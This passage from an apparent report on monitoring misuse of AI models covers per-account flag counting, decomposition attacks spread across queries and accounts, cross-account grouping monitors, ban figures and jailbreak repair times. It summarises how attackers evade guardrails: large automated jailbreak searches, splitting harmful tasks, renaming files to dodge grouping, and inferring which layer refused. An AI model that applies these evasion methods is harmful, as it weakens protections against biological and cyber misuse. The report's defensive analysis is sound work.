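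A different guarantee is possible if a classifier can abstain. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 method by Goldwasser and others that searches for two classifiers that agree on all the training data but disagree about the new input. If it finds such a pair, it abstains, which for a guardrail could mean blocking the message. The guarantee holds only if one of the classifiers the method considers is perfectly accurate, and the method has to fit new classifiers for every input.

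## How much does watching accounts over time add?

Most guardrail classifiers judge one exchange or one conversation at a time, so they treat an attacker who has failed a thousand times the same as a first-time user. A company can also record each account's requests and flags, and use that record to decide whether to warn, restrict or ban the user. This helps most against attackers who have to experiment on the live product, because their failed attempts build up on the account's record. It helps much less against people who use many accounts or already have a working jailbreak.

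### The trail an experiment leaves

The automated attack that beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology classifiers in November 2025 required a very large number of queries. Davies and colleagues report that it took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. At a twentieth of a cent per query or less, cost was not an obstacle, but flags would have been one, because the search learns from blocked attempts and so can't avoid setting off many flags.

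The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, so their results don't show how far the attack would get on a standard account. They expect that repeated flags would get such an account banned. UK AISI recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions, rather than relying only on verdicts about single ones.

A simple calculation shows how much repeated flags can reveal. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of exchanges, about the rate Anthropic reported for its probe system. An ordinary account with 1,000 exchanges would then produce half a flag on average. If flags are independent, the number of flags $X$ roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of ten or more is

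$$
P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-0.5}\,0.5^k}{k!} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-10},
$$

or about one in six billion. Even among ten million such accounts, chance would almost never produce one with ten flags. An attacker who set off the classifier on half of all attempts would get there after about 20.

Bans could therefore make the attack much more expensive. If half of the 660,000 queries triggered a flag and the company banned each account after its tenth flag, the attacker would need 33,000 accounts. At an assumed price of $1 per account, the attack's cost would rise from $330 to more than $33,000.

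### Why ten flags don't prove an attack

In practice, an account's flags are correlated, because people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly. Suppose a biologist's questions set off the classifier 1% of the time. Over 1,000 exchanges, the biologist would get ten flags on average and have a 54% chance of getting at least ten. If 10,000 of the ten million accounts belonged to such biologists and 100 to attackers, about 5,400 biologists would reach the ten-flag limit, and attackers would make up less than 2% of the accounts that reached it.

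The content of flagged requests can help separate attackers from honest users. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-copies of requests the system has already refused, which it describes as a strong sign that someone is refining a jailbreak. But honest users also rephrase questions after a refusal, and a program may resend a blocked request automatically, so hundreds of small variations are probably much better evidence of an attack than two or three.

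### Harm spread over a history

Counting flags doesn't help if an attacker splits a project into requests that each look harmless. *SpecGuard* (2026) notes that most guard models judge individual turns and then combine the verdicts.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem with 50 dangerous multiple-choice questions about biology. GPT-5 gave the right answer only 1% of the time when asked directly. In the attack, a small model under the attacker's control split each question into harmless-looking parts, queried GPT-5 up to 12 times and combined the answers. This got 45% of the questions right. Llama Guard 3 could barely distinguish these parts from the parts of permitted biology questions, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.60.

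Showing a classifier each user's latest requests helps at first, but an attacker can push the revealing requests out of view by sending harmless ones. The team therefore kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history, however old they were. This raised the area under the curve from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a fine-tuned Llama Guard. Attackers who mixed in many harmless requests still drove up false positives for every classifier.

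A monitor may also flag an attack at the wrong time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. They counted a flag as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished split-up attacks from harmless tasks well, with an area under the curve of 0.95, but every monitor was poor at raising its first flag within that interval. A flag raised after the attack is complete can still justify a ban, but it comes too late to prevent harm such as data theft.

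### One attacker, many accounts

Tracking each account's history helps little if one person spreads requests across many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets. A program outside Claude split the operation into small tasks that looked defensive, and Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

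The team built a similar attack in which an open model, gpt-oss-120b, supervised several GPT-5.2 agents that each saw only a narrow task. On a set of hard hacking exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none by itself and 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A monitor that read each agent's transcript separately caught only about 20% of these attacks at modest false positive rates.

The team's defence groups similar requests from all accounts as they arrive. When a group collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together. The defence adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. The table compares this defence, on simulated traffic, with a monitor that judges each transcript separately.

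| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate transcripts | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Grouped across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Separate transcripts | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Grouped across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Grouping helps, but the test conditions are far easier than real ones. A large service probably has many more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack, and the team found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. Refusing 1.5% of harmless conversations would also be too much for most products.

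Six red-teamers who knew how the monitor worked then attacked it for two months under 1,159 user IDs. They could delay detection by renaming files or changing their vocabulary, which put related requests into different groups. But they also tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak under new IDs, and the monitor flagged those more often as related activity built up, so switching accounts doesn't fully hide an attacker's activity.

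Requests that honest users also send are harder to deal with, because the service can't see who will combine the answers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, work out what an ideal defender could achieve if it understood every request perfectly and knew every link between accounts that the service can observe. Let $d$ be the share of honest requests for the same kind of help that this defender must refuse to stop every attack when nobody retries. If everyone may try $R$ times and the defender may refuse at most a share $\beta$ of those honest requests, the attack success rate is at least

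$$
1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,[R - (R-1)\beta]},
$$

or zero if that is negative. In the grouping most favourable to the defender, $d$ was about 0.8%, so refusing 1% was enough to stop every attack at the first attempt. With two attempts per request, at least 37% of attacks succeed, and with 16, at least 92%. To stop a persistent attacker, the defender has to refuse every attempt, and honest users who look the same get the same repeated refusals.

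This result depends on counting every refusal separately. If the developer instead counts honest users who never get an answer, the proof shows that retries don't worsen the trade-off.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies on 91 tasks, allowing each to refuse up to 1% of honest requests for the same help and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. One policy, *TwinGate* (2026), was an earlier system from some of the same researchers and had beaten three simpler defences in its original evaluation. In the new tests, it either blocked nothing or refused 43% to 63% of unrelated requests. A hypothetical defender that knew who would combine the answers stopped every attack without refusing any honest request. Better text classifiers can't provide that knowledge, but reliable identity checks might provide some of it.

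### Bans and identity checks

Anthropic has published ban counts since 2025, first in *Platform Security* (2025), then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January 2026 update.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

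Anthropic's account bans rose nearly eightfold to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to its July 2026 update. The recent totals include violations unrelated to jailbreaks, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, and don't show how quickly Anthropic caught anyone. The company overturned 3% to 4% of the bans that users appealed, but few banned users appealed, so this isn't an error rate for all bans. Many banned users may have opened another account.

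More direct evidence shows that Anthropic finds some serious misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarises a September 2026 report on operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case, Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it concerned distillation, which means using a model's output to train another model. Stronger classifiers may explain this, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three months of that period, and the report could cover only misuse that Anthropic had noticed.

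Identity checks make a ban harder to escape. Anthropic was rolling them out for a few uses of Claude in spring 2026, according to Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Attackers would find 33,000 identity documents much harder to get than 33,000 email addresses, though criminals can buy or steal some. Anthropic's published ban figures don't separate verified accounts from others, so it's unclear from them how much the checks help. Anthropic also uses identity in its verified-access programmes, to loosen the rules for people with a legitimate need.

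### Attacks that arrive finished

An attacker who experiments elsewhere may set off few flags or none. McKenzie and colleagues prepared their transferred attack, which had a 33% success rate, on a stand-in pipeline. The target was the open model Qwen3-14B, guarded by classifiers based on Gemma 2. The transferred attack took 15 hours of Nvidia H100 time and at most 40 attempts per request on the target. The stage-by-stage attack had a 71% success rate but took 507 hours and far more queries to the target.

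The stage-by-stage attack relied on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. McKenzie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's API revealed this, and that an attacker could infer it for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. They recommend making all refusals look alike, for instance by having the main model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request. Response times can also reveal the layer, so they suggest running every stage even after an early one has blocked the message, which uses more computation.

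The gap between 71% and 33% is only a rough measure of the effect of concealment, because the two attacks also used different methods. The researchers also chose the transferred jailbreak by testing candidates on separate parts of the target, which a real attacker might not be able to do. Concealment also wouldn't have removed the only signal used in the UK institute's search against Claude, which was whether a request was refused. To make transfer harder, McKenzie and colleagues advise companies not to publish their safeguard models or closely related models.

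A company can also conceal too much. After criticism of Fable 5's hidden limit on help with AI development, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). A company can tell users this without saying which layer was responsible.

### Finding and repairing jailbreaks

Since a finished jailbreak may produce no flags, companies also pay people to report jailbreaks they find. Anthropic's private bug bounties, run through HackerOne, have exposed serious weaknesses in the classifiers, but participants missed the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found against the cascade.

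Repair times range from a day or less for Sangfor's automated system to just under three weeks for Anthropic's classifier against the Amazon technique. Davies and colleagues told the companies about their attack at least six weeks before publishing it, but UK AISI gives no figures for how well the resulting defences work.

These times leave out how long a jailbreak works before anyone notices. Suppose attackers need $F$ days to find a new jailbreak after each repair, and the company needs $D$ days to discover it and $r$ days to fix it. A working jailbreak then exists for a share

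$$
\frac{D + r}{F + D + r}
$$

of the time. If $F$ is 30 and $D$ is 10, cutting the repair time from 18 days to one lowers this share from 48% to 27%. If discovery takes 60 days, the same improvement lowers it only from 72% to 67%. Fast retraining therefore needs fast discovery to be worth much.

### Privacy, retention and open models

How much privacy users lose depends on what the company stores. Counting flags requires one number per account. The per-user defence keeps up to 30 requests, while the cross-account monitor keeps suspicious conversations from many people and shows some of them together to a language model. Biologists and security workers set off more flags, so their work is more likely to end up in these records.

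Longer retention helps catch slower attackers. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5, someone who sent one part of a project every two months would never have two parts in storage at once. But stored conversations can interest governments. Anthropic says a US agency can ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days, though the request alone doesn't require the company to hand anything over. Identity checks make these records more sensitive by attaching a real name.

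None of these measures applies to a model that people run on their own computers. Once a developer has published the weights, users need no account, the developer sees no flags, and anyone can leave out the classifiers. Later fixes don't change copies already downloaded. A company that hosts an open model can monitor its own customers, but those customers can run it on their own hardware instead.

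Open models also make closed ones harder to monitor. In the distributed hacking attack, gpt-oss-120b held the whole plan. If an attacker ran that model privately, GPT-5.2's provider would see only fragments of the plan.
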